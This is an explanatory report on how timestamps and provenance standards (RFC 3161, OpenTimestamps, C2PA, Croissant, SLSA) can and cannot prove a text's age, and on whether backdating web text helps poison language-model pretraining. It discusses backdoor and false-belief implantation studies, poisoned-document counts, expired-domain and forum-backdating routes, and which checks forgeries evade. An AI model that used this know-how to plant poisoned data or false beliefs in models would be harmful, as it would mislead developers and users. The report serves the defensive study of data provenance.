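To prove that C was in the set, its owner needs C, H(D) and the combined hash of A and B. A checker computes H(C), combines it with H(D), combines that result with the hash for A and B, and checks whether the final hash matches the published root. The proof must also include the order of the hashes in each pair.

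Doubling the number of documents adds only one hash to each proof. With 1,048,576 documents (2²⁰), a proof contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A plain list of all the hashes would take about 34 million bytes.

| Documents in the set | Hashes in each proof | Size of each proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 320 bytes |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 4,294,967,296 | 32 | 1,024 bytes |

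The last row is large enough to cover one of Common Crawl's regular crawls, which usually contain two or three billion pages. Common Crawl could fix the contents of an entire crawl by publishing a single 32-byte number.

Only the root has to be public. Bayer and colleagues suggest printing it in a newspaper advertisement, which libraries would then keep on microfilm. Surety, the company Haber and Stornetta founded, began doing this in the New York Times in 1995. A forger would have to alter copies of the newspaper in libraries around the world. But the proof is useless if the root is lost. Haber and Stornetta acknowledge in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* that the scheme needs certain hash values to remain available.

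Timestamps can also become unreliable as faster computers and better mathematics make old signatures and hash functions breakable. A document's holder can preserve the proof by timestamping the document and its old certificate together with a newer method before anyone breaks the old one. The new timestamp shows that the old certificate existed before anyone could have faked it. Haber and Stornetta originally proposed restamping only the certificate, but Bayer and colleagues corrected this because it would fail if the hash function linking the certificate to the document were broken.

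### Who records the time

Most timestamping services use a simpler scheme, described in RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001. A time-stamp authority receives a hash, adds the time from its own clock, signs both and sends them back as a certificate. The standard doesn't require the authority to link its certificates to one another, so a dishonest employee or a thief with the secret key could sign one for any past date. Users depend on the authority's reputation and on audits. EU law presumes that a timestamp from an officially approved provider is accurate unless someone proves otherwise.

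The programmer Peter Todd designed OpenTimestamps so that users wouldn't have to trust an authority. It builds a hash tree from many people's requests and puts the root in a Bitcoin transaction. According to Todd, one transaction can cover an unlimited number of timestamps, which makes them free for users. Each block of Bitcoin transactions contains the hash of the previous block, much as in Haber and Stornetta's chain, and the Bitcoin white paper cites three of their papers. Replacing an old block would require redoing the computation behind it and every later block. A block's stated time can be off by an hour or two, which hardly matters when distinguishing a 2021 text from a 2024 one. According to slides from the free-software conference SFSCON (2025), dozens of companies use OpenTimestamps.

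A public append-only log is a hash tree that its operator can extend but can't rewrite without detection. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers developed after intruders broke into the Dutch company DigiNotar in 2011 and issued false security certificates for websites. The operator regularly signs a new root. Anyone can ask for proof that an entry is in the log and that today's tree still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. The operator could still show different versions to different people, so outsiders have to compare the roots they receive.

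| Method | Where the time comes from | What it would take to fake a past date |
|---|---|---|
| Linked certificates | The service's clock | A false chain long enough to exhaust the challenger |
| RFC 3161 authority | The authority's clock | A dishonest authority or a stolen key |
| OpenTimestamps | The Bitcoin block | Rewriting years of Bitcoin's history |
| Public append-only log | The operator's clock | Rewriting the log without any outsider noticing |

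Certificate Transparency logs record the certificates that websites use for encrypted connections, not the text on their pages. If the gardening club's domain has no logged certificate before 2026, the website may be new. But many small websites in 2011 didn't use encryption, and an old domain can have a new owner, so the logs are weak evidence of the site's age either way.

### A timestamp only sets the latest possible date

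A timestamp, like a capture date, does not show how much older the text is than the stamp, because any amount of time can pass between writing a document and stamping it. Haber and Stornetta therefore regard a timestamp only as "evidence that a document has not been back-dated".

The gardening-club article could get a valid timestamp in May 2026, but this would prove only that the article existed then. An honest club that found a genuine 2011 newsletter on an old disk that month could also get only a May 2026 timestamp, because no honest service would issue one for a past date. The cryptographic evidence would therefore be the same for both documents.

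Proving that a text is no older than a certain date requires it to contain something that nobody could have known earlier. Bitcoin's first block contains a headline from The Times of 3 January 2009, so nobody could have finished the block much before then. A forger who wants a text to look old has no use for this method. Haber and Stornetta found one situation in which a timestamp sets both the earliest and latest possible dates, when a record is made and stamped in the same event. Their example is a telephone exchange that links each call to the one before. Publishing software could similarly stamp each article as it goes online, but this would prove only when the article was published, and the author might have written it years earlier.

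A timestamp also doesn't show whether a text is true. An attacker who timestamps a false article in 2026 can prove in 2036 that the article is at least ten years old.

### Which old collections have hashes?

In 2017, Todd used OpenTimestamps to stamp 750 million files from the Internet Archive, including books, videos and images. This partly fulfilled the wish, from about 2015, for cryptographic timestamps on all data. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* says these were all the Archive's files. Digital Journal's *Internet Archive 'carbon dated' using Bitcoin technology* says they were "the vast majority" and adds that they did not yet include the Wayback Machine's snapshots of web pages. That was a big gap, since the Wayback Machine already held hundreds of billions of pages.

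The timestamps are good evidence for scanned books, because a file that matches one existed by 2017, five years before ChatGPT. But a match doesn't show that a book dated 1880 comes from 1880, since the library may have filed it under the wrong century before the timestamp was made. A missing timestamp is only weak evidence of forgery, because libraries have uploaded many genuine books since 2017.

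Other large collections have hashes too, but mostly without an independent timestamp.

| Collection | What the hashes cover | Main weakness as proof of age |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Archive items | Each file | The 2017 timestamps left out page snapshots and cannot cover later uploads |
| Common Crawl | Each captured page | Common Crawl publishes the hashes itself |
| Wikipedia's downloadable copies | Each large file, containing many articles | A single article can't be checked without the whole file |
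| Code stored in Git | Each version of a project and its history | The dates come from programmers' computers |

A hash stored beside a file can reveal accidental damage, but anyone who can change the file can probably change the hash too. Trusting the date then means trusting the organisation that stores both. This isn't a serious weakness for Common Crawl, because many researchers downloaded its old crawls and could compare their copies. For Wikipedia and Git, an old copy held by someone else would also be better evidence than the published hash alone.

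Archives could timestamp their old collections now at very little cost. This would prove only that the contents existed by 2026, but it would stop anyone from slipping a new forgery into a 2015 web crawl in 2028. However, forgeries already in a collection would get the same timestamp as everything else, and a careless reader might take it as confirmation of their claimed dates.

### Five kinds of provenance record

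Timestamps apply to individual files. Provenance records contain more information, such as who made something and what happened to it afterwards. No single standard covers every stage from a web page to a finished model, so a developer might have to combine several.

| Standard | What it describes | Date it records | Who signs or vouches for it | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA | An image, video, text or other media file | Times the signer states, with an optional timestamp from an authority | The holder of a signing certificate | 2.3 (January 2026), then 2.4 |
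| Data Provenance Standards | A dataset | When the data was generated and when the dataset came out | A named issuer | 1.0.0 (2024), OASIS draft (May 2026) |
| Croissant | A machine-learning dataset | When the dataset came out, and optionally its creation and last change | Nobody has to sign | 1.0 (2024) |
| SLSA | How a piece of software was built | When the build started and finished | The build service, except at the lowest level | 1.0 (2023), 1.2 (2025) |
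| Software bill of materials | The components of a product | When somebody compiled the list | A named author, who may sign it | Several formats, including SPDX 3.0 (2024) |

None of these dates comes from an independent check of when the text was written. Most describe the record, the dataset or the software. C2PA and the Data Provenance Standards allow a creation date, which is the closest to what a developer wants, but somebody has to type it in or copy it from elsewhere.

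### C2PA and signed media

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) develops a standard for signed histories of media files, which it markets as Content Credentials. A camera or editing program attaches a manifest that contains statements about the file, such as how it was made or edited, along with a hash of the content and a digital signature. If anyone changes the content afterwards, the hash no longer matches.

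The signing program can also send a hash to a time-stamp authority. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains that the main purpose of the timestamp is to show that the signature was made while the signer's certificate was valid. Without a timestamp, a signature would become hard to check after the certificate expires. C2PA's implementation guidance says that someone can also add a timestamp later in a separate manifest. That timestamp would carry the later date, so it would not help a forger make a text look older.

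A signature's reliability depends on the certificate behind it. C2PA (2025) describes a list of trusted certificate issuers and another of trusted time-stamp authorities. An earlier, temporary list stopped accepting new certificates on 1 January 2026. Companies can also have their products assessed under a conformance programme, which checks that a product "correctly creates, signs, and reads C2PA manifests" (Content Authenticity Initiative, *Raising the bar for trust*). A product can do all of this correctly even when the date is false. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* likewise notes that C2PA isn't meant to determine directly whether content is trustworthy.

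C2PA has more support for pictures and video than for text. TikTok joined its steering committee in July 2026 (C2PA, 2026), and C2PA published its *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) the same month. This suggests that large companies are still adopting the standard, but it doesn't show how many files have a valid manifest.

Text is harder because a plain sentence has no separate place to store a manifest. PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* lists three solutions in version 2.4 of the C2PA standard. A web page can hold the manifest in its code, and a structured file, such as a program, can hold it in a comment. For plain text, the software converts the manifest into a run of invisible characters that survive copying and pasting. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text*, brought this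 last method to the attention of the committee that maintains Unicode, the international standard for characters. They note that it uses 256 characters intended for selecting variants of a visible character. C2PA recommends the method only where nothing else is feasible, according to Docs.rs' *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*.

A pretraining pipeline would probably destroy all three kinds of manifest. Main-text extraction discards most of a page's code, and cleaning software often removes unusual invisible characters. As with any hash, the developer would have to check the manifest before cleaning the text, then store the result of the check.

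The biggest limitation for old text is that C2PA published its first specification in January 2022, so no blog post from 2011 has a C2PA signature from that year. A developer who accepted only signed text would have to throw out nearly all web text from before ChatGPT, which is the material the date filter was supposed to keep.

### The Data Provenance Standards

The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, wrote these standards for firms that buy and share datasets. Nineteen members, including IBM, Mastercard, Pfizer and Walmart, worked on version 1.0.0, which came out in July 2024, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The standards organisation OASIS (2025) announced in March 2025 that it would take over the work, with support from Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat.

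Bobbit, a Cisco engineer who co-chairs the OASIS committee, writes in *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* that a record in this format covers eight areas: the data's source, history, legal rights, privacy protection, recency (when the data was generated), type, intended use and restrictions. Bobbit also lists creation and issue dates among the basic information. The difference between these dates matters because a collection of genuine blog posts from 2011 and a collection of forgeries might both have a 2026 issue date.

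The new version is still a draft. OASIS (2026) reports that the committee approved it with six votes, one more than it needed. The public review ran until 12 June, according to OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026). OASIS also says that the Alliance's framework has become part of the model cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. Developers fill in these descriptions of their models themselves.

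The most detailed account of the standards in use is IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024). IBM asked dataset developers and researchers to describe several types of dataset, then had its AI ethics staff check the entries for completeness and accuracy. IBM says reviews became faster, but it gives no figures and acknowledges that other changes to its technology and procedures contributed. It also helped write the standards, so it was not a neutral tester.

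The test was mainly about whether a common format saves time. IBM says public provenance information can be wrong or missing, and that its staff then have to follow up by hand. A standard can make a missing date obvious because its field is empty, but a wrong date fills the field just as a correct one would.

These records also describe each dataset as a whole. If a compiler states that a collection of 10 million pages dates from 2005 to 2015, a reader can't tell from that statement that one article was written in 2026. To help detect a planted page, the record would need a date for every document and some indication of each date's source.

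### Records borrowed from software

Croissant is a format for describing machine-learning datasets, developed at MLCommons, an industry consortium. Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML generate Croissant descriptions automatically for datasets they host, so it is probably the most widely used format of its kind. A description must include the dataset's publication date and can include a hash for each file. The hash lets a developer who downloads the dataset later detect swapped content, but not a false page that was in the dataset from the beginning.

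SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) began at Google to prevent tampering with software. It records which source files went into a program, which service built it and when. At the higher levels, the build service signs the record, so a programmer can't simply invent one. The package library npm and the code-hosting site GitHub both support it. A developer could use the same approach for a corpus, with a signed record of which cleaning program turned which crawl files into which training files. This would make it much harder for an insider to add poisoned pages partway through the process, but it wouldn't stop poisoned pages that were already in the crawl.

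A software bill of materials lists a product's components. An American executive order of 2021 pushed the government's software suppliers to provide these bills, and newer versions of the two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can also list datasets and AI models. The US government's 2021 list of minimum contents includes a timestamp for when someone compiled the bill, which doesn't show when the components were made. If a dataset were found to be poisoned, a company could search its bills for every model that used it.

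### Government guidance and EU disclosure

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *AI Data Security* with partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance recommends using reliable sources, tracking where data came from, checking hashes, signing trusted versions of a dataset and keeping an append-only record of changes. It also covers web data, including how attackers can buy expired domains to swap a dataset's contents, and suggests that developers ask dataset suppliers for assurances about poisoning.

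The agencies' advice is sensible for protecting data once a developer has it, but before that they rely mostly on the developer's choice of sources. A hash computed in 2026 can't show whether the page was genuine at that time. The guidance is also voluntary, and its publication doesn't show that the leading laboratories follow it.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission released in July 2025. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Developers list the main public datasets they used and describe their licensed, scraped, user-supplied and synthetic data. For scraped data, they give the period over which their crawlers collected it and name the top 10% of domains by amount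 of content, though smaller companies can name fewer domains.

The collection period only shows when pages were captured, so it wouldn't reveal that a page from April 2026 was backdated to 2011. A small gardening website would also be unlikely to make the top 10%. The template is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest in the data, so it would be unreasonable to expect it to detect forgeries. But it could help outsiders notice that a model relied heavily on a source that later turned out to be bad.

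### One backdated article, seven valid records

In this invented example, the author of the gardening-club article gets a timestamp for the page and signs it with C2PA software, entering 12 June 2011 as the creation date. An honest compiler then adds the page to a dataset of old gardening blogs, and an AI company trains on the dataset.

| Record | What it contains | Is it accurate? |
|---|---|---|
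| RFC 3161 timestamp | The article's hash, May 2026 | Yes |
| C2PA manifest | Creation date of 12 June 2011, the signature, a timestamp from May 2026 | All except the creation date |
| Data provenance record | The compiler's name, data generated 2005–2015 | All except the dates |
| Croissant description | Dataset published in July 2026, with hashes of its files | Yes |
| SLSA build record | Which files the software combined, and when | Yes |
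| Bill of materials | The dataset's name, supplier and version | Yes |
| EU summary | The name of the dataset | Yes |

Every hash matches and every signature is valid. The false date enters at the second step, when the author types it, and the compiler repeats it in good faith, after which it has a respectable company's name attached. The software at each step correctly confirms who made the record and that nobody has altered it since, but no step checks whether the article was written in 2011.

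A careful developer might notice the gap of almost fifteen years between the creation date and the timestamp, but genuine 2011 newsletters that a club signed in 2026 would have the same gap. To tell the fake documents from the genuine ones, the developer would need other evidence, such as an old capture by Common Crawl.

Supporters of provenance standards could reply that a signature makes a false claim traceable, even if it doesn't stop people from lying. If an investigator proves that the article is new, the signature connects it to a certificate, and the developer can remove everything signed with that certificate. The other records show which datasets and models contain the article. Without them, the developer might have to search hundreds of millions of documents for copies that other websites had reworded.

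I think this is right for companies that sell data, because they have contracts, customers and a reputation to lose. A supplier who knowingly signed a false date would leave evidence for a lawsuit. It is much less convincing for the author of a single web page, who could sign under the name of a made-up club, if he could get a certificate, and then drop the name. In addition, the conformance programme assesses products, so a valid signature might identify only the app that made the record, not the person who typed the date.

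Tracing also starts only after someone notices the forgery, and the forger can avoid the risk by not signing. An unsigned page dated 2011 looks normal because almost every genuine page from 2011 is unsigned too.

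## Would an old date make poisoned text more effective?

A forger can easily put a false date on a web page, but gains from doing so only if the date changes what happens to the text. An old date might get the text into a corpus that would otherwise exclude it, lead developers to train on it more often, let it skip some checks, or make a model more likely to accept its claims.

### Getting into the corpus

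*DataComp-LM* (2024) describes DCLM-Pool, a large pretraining corpus built from Common Crawl's captures from 2013 to 2022. Its compilers left out later captures to avoid large amounts of machine-written text and to hold some data back for later use. Most developers don't seem to set a cutoff like this. DCLM-Pool goes by capture date, so it would exclude the gardening-club article whatever date was on the page, but the same article posted openly in 2021 could have got in.

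Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, by contrast, kept the later crawls. Its compilers counted phrases that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry", in each crawl and found that their frequency was roughly constant until early 2023, then rose steeply. They also trained two small models on text from each crawl, 192 models in all, and the latest crawls produced some of the better ones. They concluded that machine-written text did no drastic harm, at least in small training runs.

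Researchers who build AI-text detectors often use publication dates to select examples of human writing. *DetectRL-X* (2026) uses only sources published before 2022, and *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) discards data released after ChatGPT. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) uses 34,925 abstracts dated 2009 to 2018 in a bibliographic database and assumes that people wrote them. *MELD* (2026) is stricter and requires every recorded version of a paper to predate 2021, which excludes old papers with later revisions.

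Most of these dates come from journals, platforms or databases, so an author can't change them as easily as the date on a blog. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian texts, also confirms each date by two independent methods. If an attacker got AI-written text into such a collection, a detector trained on the collection might learn to classify similar text as human-written. That would be an advantage of backdating, but nobody seems to have tested it.

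A claimed date matters most for vintage language models. TypewriterLM's filter accepted books by their catalogue dates, so a newly written book would need a false date to get past it. But few people use these models. Some yearly models also have strict cutoffs, and the ones that Arunkumar and colleagues tested have only about 1.3 to 1.6 billion parameters. *DatedGPT*, one of these families, sorts its text by crawl year, so a false date on a page would not help there.

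### Getting repeated

Developers often train several times on text they value, so any poison in it is repeated too. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on its 54-billion-token corpus for 2.59 passes, or about 140 billion tokens in total. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two models trained four times on the same 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text.

Developers repeat small collections of good text the most in training, because there isn't enough of it to fill a run. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) gives books and curated websites as examples of such collections. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text. Its compilers assumed that their smaller sources were high quality and repeated them six times in a trillion-token run. A forged book in one of those sources would also get six repeats. A false date could help the book qualify for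 the corpus, since copyright expires.

None of these developers gives extra weight to a document for being old, though. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that repeating text according to its quality score worked better than discarding the weaker text. *K2-V2* (2025) uses the number of duplicates as a rough sign of quality. A web document with 2 to 5 duplicates gets three times the normal weight, and one with over 1,000 gets ten times. Pages that have been online for years can build up duplicates as each new crawl captures them, so this rule may favour text that really is old. A page that first appeared in 2026 would lack those earlier captures, even if it carried an older date.

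It is also unclear whether showing a model the same poisoned document again helps an attacker as much as showing it a new one. If it did, an attacker would need only about 97 documents, rather than the 250 that produced gibberish in one experiment, if the model made 2.59 passes over the corpus, and 42 if it made six. Repeats should have some effect, because later passes fall in separate training steps, which Souly and colleagues suspect matter.

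*Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) tested the effect of repetition more directly, by fine-tuning small models for up to ten passes over the same data. With 0.05% of the data poisoned, the backdoor in two of the models almost never worked during the first three passes, then began to work much more often. But with only five poisoned samples, too many passes could weaken a backdoor. The researchers think the models had memorised those samples whole and no longer recognised the trigger in other code.

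Variety seems to matter for false claims as well. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared training on many kinds of document with training on paraphrases of a single description, and found that variety was a key reason a model applied a false fact in new situations. Training six times on one forged article is therefore probably less effective than training once on each of six different ones.

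### Escaping checks

An old date would help an attacker if developers ran AI-text detectors only on recent documents. This would be a reasonable way to save computing time, but none of the pretraining corpora described above is documented as being filtered this way. DCLM-Pool comes closest because its date cutoff excludes some AI-generated text, but the cutoff is based on when a page was captured, not the date on the document.

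Many developers may not run a detector for synthetic text, in which case an old date wouldn't help a page get past one. Hugging Face knew of no foolproof way to detect synthetic text, and it used the phrase counts to study the crawls, not to remove pages.

Ordinary quality filters also let through a lot of undisguised bad material. *Anti-AI in the Wild* tested code from Poison Fountain, a tool for feeding defective material to AI crawlers. A reproduction of the filters for StarCoder2, a code model, kept 93.6% of the code, although an audit found defects in 66.5% of the samples it checked.

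Cleaning a historical corpus can accidentally help a forger. Luo and colleagues deleted web addresses, library stamps and publishers' details so that their model would not learn from modern additions to old books. If a forged book contained a stray web address, this step would remove the clue and keep the book. A developer could avoid this by flagging such books for inspection before cleaning them.

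### Being believed

A model might learn to trust some kinds of text more than others. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) demonstrated this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people made-up aliases and trained the model on definitions, such as one stating that "xyz" meant Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which served as source labels. The training data also contained questions about the aliases, with answers that always agreed with definitions under one label and always contradicted definitions under the other.

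The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. These definitions were correct under both labels, but the model later answered questions about the aliases better when their definitions had the reliable label, because it had learned to absorb more from that source.

The effect was small but statistically clear. It first became noticeable at a billion parameters, grew with model size, and disappeared when the label no longer predicted which definitions were correct. In one test, the model did better with a label it had never seen than with the reliable one, which is hard to explain. The experiments used toy data and random strings, so they don't show that a model would treat a date the same way.

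An old date would work like the reliable label only if text with old dates agreed with the rest of the corpus more often than newer text does. I see little reason to expect this for a year like 2011. On subjects that change, such as who leads a country, old pages often contradict newer ones, and a model could just as easily learn to discount the old pages.

Some developers put real source labels in front of their training documents. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes adding each document's web domain for the first 90% of training, then omitting it so that the finished model works without it. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them. Labels for quality and topic made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) likewise found that only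 detailed labels sped up training. These studies measured how quickly models learned and did not test whether models gave some sources more credence than others.

The labels also seldom include a date. The released model in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) learned from labels for content type, language, domain and source. But a blog post's address often contains its publication date, so a model trained with full addresses would be exposed to a forged date there.

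There is better evidence that a claim's source affects a model's answer when claims in the prompt conflict. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models tend to favor claims from governments over those from newspapers, and claims from newspapers over those from individuals and social media users. If sources have a similar effect during training, a forger might gain more by imitating an official website than by changing the year.

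Studies that implant false facts suggest that other factors matter too, including the claim's plausibility. Slocum and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 AI-written documents supporting a false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model usually kept the belief even after the researchers told it that it had been trained on something false, or had another model argue against it. Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, were much more fragile. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also used 40,000 documents per claim. One was the false historical claim that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban they actually rejected. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that beliefs instilled by training on 10,000 documents per claim resisted challenges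 better than beliefs set through the prompt.

No published training experiment seems to have varied the claimed date. *Fresh in memory* (2025) is about how recently in training a model learned something, not the date on the document. Oh and colleagues varied collection dates only on pages that a model was reading, not in its training data. A direct test would train two models on the same poisoned articles, dated 2011 for one and 2026 for the other. Until someone runs that test, the idea that models give more credit to old text is only a guess.

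### Reasons to use today's date

An old date could make a page less visible in AI search tools, which often use a language model to rank results. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested seven models for this effect in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*. Each model ranked 100 passages by relevance to a query. The researchers then added invented publication dates, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the last in one-year steps, and had the model rank the passages again.

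All seven models moved newer passages up. The average date of the top ten moved 0.8 to 4.8 years later, depending on the model and the set of queries. Completely reversing the list would have moved it 90 years later, so relevance still mattered far more than the date, although one passage moved 95 places.

In another test, the models chose between two passages that people had rated equally relevant. When Fang and colleagues dated the preferred passage 1980 and the other 2025, up to 25% of choices switched on average.

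Both tests probably exaggerate the preference for new pages. The passages a model most preferred always got the oldest dates, so any random change in its choices would look like a preference for recent text. Swapping the dates would have helped separate random changes from a real preference. Still, nothing in the results suggests that an old date would help a page in search.

Backdating also limits what the text can be about. A page dated 2011 can't recommend a medicine approved in 2024 or criticise a company founded in 2020 without revealing that the date is false. Someone who wants to influence what models say about current products, companies or politicians has to write about the present.

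Effective backdating also takes more work. A forger can easily put a false year on their own website, but this doesn't change the capture date, and getting a forgery into a library or an old archive is much harder. Posting under today's date avoids this work, and most pretraining corpora include recent text.

### When the date is part of the lie

Backdating helps most when the false claim is about the past. A letter about a secret wartime order is much better evidence if it seems to date from the war, which is why somebody forged the Himmler papers. If the event is obscure, a model may have read few documents that contradict the forgery. The experiments with implanted facts suggest that a plausible claim of this kind would be easier to plant than one that conflicts with basic knowledge, although they used thousands of documents rather than one letter.

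An old date also helps with false precedent, a claim that somebody did or said something first. Wright needed documents from before October 2008 because later ones could not support his claim to have invented Bitcoin. In a hypothetical case, a company that wants to challenge a rival's 2015 patent might plant a forum post describing the same device and date it 2009, because the post would be useless with its real date. A researcher who asks a model trained on the post might then get the answer that the invention was already known.

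The other case where an old date helps is a corpus with a strict cutoff, provided that its compilers trust claimed dates. The text's subject doesn't matter there, because even a harmless new text needs a false date to get in.

The advice about green beans fits none of these cases. It is equally wrong in any year, and most developers would accept or reject the page without considering its date. The false date might even work against its author, since proof that the page was new would cast doubt on the rest of the website.

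## By which routes could forged old text reach a training corpus?

An old date helps a poisoner mainly when a corpus has a strict cutoff or when the lie is about the past. Either way, the text has to get into the corpus with its false date attached, which is much easier by some routes than others. In the table, a "real case" means somebody has faked or borrowed an old date by that route, usually for money, attention or propaganda. None of the real cases is a known attempt to poison a model.

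| Route | Who sets the date | Independent check | What would expose a forgery | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets frozen and hashed before 2022 | The compiler | Hashes and copies that other people saved | A file that no longer matches | Laboratory test for lists of links, otherwise inference |
| Old crawls at a trusted host | The host's crawler | Copies that researchers downloaded years ago | A page missing from the older copies | Inference |
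| New crawls sorted by claimed date | The page's owner | Earlier captures of the page | Text missing from an earlier capture, or post numbers out of order | Real cases |
| Expired domains with an old reputation | The new owner | Registration records and earlier captures | A change of owner or subject | Real cases of spam, laboratory test of poisoning |
| Uploads to digital libraries and research repositories | The uploader or a cataloguer | The upload date and other libraries' copies | An "old" work that no other catalogue lists | Real cases for journals, inference for books |
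| Code histories | The programmer's computer | The hosting site's log of uploads | References to software that came later | Inference |
| Privately bought archives | The seller | Custody records and surviving originals | Material missing from older backups or printed copies | Inference |

### Old datasets and old crawls

A developer who saved a dataset and its hash in 2021 can check in 2026 that nobody has changed it. A forger could alter the copy that new users download, but anyone who checked it against the old hash would notice. Any forgeries already in the dataset in 2021 would remain, although few people then had a reason to fake old text to influence a language model.

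Datasets that only list web addresses are less safe, as Carlini and colleagues showed for image datasets. A text dataset made of links would presumably have the same weakness unless it included a hash of each page.

Common Crawl's old crawls are also hard to falsify, because many researchers have their own copies. Without those copies, a host's good reputation would not be enough to rule out tampering, as the altered snapshots at Archive.today showed.

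Neither source can grow, which is a drawback. A corpus frozen in 2021 can't include old material that became available later, such as the Harvard library collection that TypewriterLM's developers used.

### Backdated posts on a physics forum

The closest precedent for fake-vintage text in bulk comes from PhysicsForums, a homework-help site founded in 2001. According to the blog investigation *PhysicsForums and the Dead Internet Theory*, somebody added an estimated 115,000 machine-written posts to old threads between March 2023 and February 2024. The posts carried old dates and the names of at least 110 existing users.

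One of these users, ravenprp, appeared to have written 2,891 posts, but a Wayback Machine snapshot from 2019 lists only 74. The extra posts present him as a structural engineer, a biologist and a hiring manager at a chemical plant. A post dated 2007 describes him as a language model developed by OpenAI, which was founded in 2015. Another post, under the name of the site's founder, Greg Bernhardt, wrongly claims that 0.999… does not equal 1.

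The investigators found the posts through their numbers, which the forum assigns in the order posts enter its database. A post dated 2007 with a number from 2023 must have been added later. When the investigators plotted a random sample of 30,000 posts, they saw clusters of these mismatches in 2023 and early 2024.

Some mismatches arose innocently when PhysicsForums merged with another site, MathHelpBoards, in 2022 and imported about 150,000 posts with their original dates. A developer who deleted every out-of-order post would therefore have removed more genuine old posts than machine-written ones.

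In *Official Response to "Allegations of AI misuse in PF"*, Bernhardt took sole responsibility. He said he had been trying to revive threads with few or no replies because forum activity was declining. He believed, but couldn't be certain, that the accounts he had used belonged to spammers from a decade earlier. He also said he had removed the AI material.

There is no sign that Bernhardt meant to influence a language model. But a crawler that visited in 2024 could have collected these posts, and a developer who sorted them by claimed date would have placed them in the 2000s. Comparing that crawl with one from 2019 would reveal the additions. Comparing it with a newer crawl might also help, if the cleanup was complete.

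### Backdated propaganda

Two propaganda sites promoted by Russian government sources, Reliable Recent News and WarOnFakes, also backdated articles, but by much less. Heppell, Bontcheva and Scarton (2023), in *Analysing State-Backed Propaganda Websites*, collected 14,053 language versions of 3,447 articles from the two sites. Both use WordPress, which lets a publisher choose any date but numbers articles in the order they were created, so the researchers looked for articles numbered higher than others with later dates.

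| Language | Share backdated | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 39.4% | 8 days | 34 days |
| Spanish | 11.5% | 9 days | 136 days |
| German | 11.1% | 7 days | 104 days |
| French | 10.2% | 9 days | 109 days |
| Chinese | 8.4% | 15 days | 136 days |
| Italian | 6.9% | 4 days | 26 days |
| English | 0.2% | 1 day | 2 days |

These shares add up to about 1,300 articles, or 9% of the collection. Heppell and colleagues think the sites translated some articles only when a campaign needed them, then gave the translations the originals' dates to make them look timely. The few English cases probably arose by accident, when the sites scheduled articles a day or two ahead.

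Changes this small could move an article across a cutoff date only if its real date was close to the cutoff. Still, both sites routinely gave false dates to large numbers of articles. The wider network was still operating in 2026, according to DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026).

Article numbers are easy to check, but a developer has to do so before the main-text extractor discards them. The site's owner also controls the database that the numbers come from, so the check is more likely to catch a careless owner than a careful one.

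### Old news sites with new owners

When a publication closes and stops paying for its domain, someone else can register the domain and inherit its links and reputation. One entrepreneur in Serbia runs more than 2,000 revived sites, including the former site of the Hong Kong newspaper Apple Daily, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck*. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) describes a scam that used many lapsed domains, including one connected to a financial blogger who had died. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Someone Has Brought Cambridge Analytica Back as a Zombie Slop Farm* that the former website of Cambridge Analytica, the data firm that closed in 2018, is now an AI content farm.

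These sites mostly publish new articles and have little reason to hide the date. They are a problem for a filter that trusts a domain because of its past, but a date filter would usually assign their articles to the right year.

Some new owners of defunct news sites mix old and new material, which makes the two harder to separate. The Southwest Journal, a Minneapolis newspaper, closed at the end of 2020. Twin Cities Business' *Zombie Newspaper Sites Rise from the Grave* found a few of its real articles still on the revived site under invented bylines, next to new junk. Willison quotes the journalist Spencer Ackerman, who found one of his articles on a revived Washington Independent, credited to a person who probably never existed.

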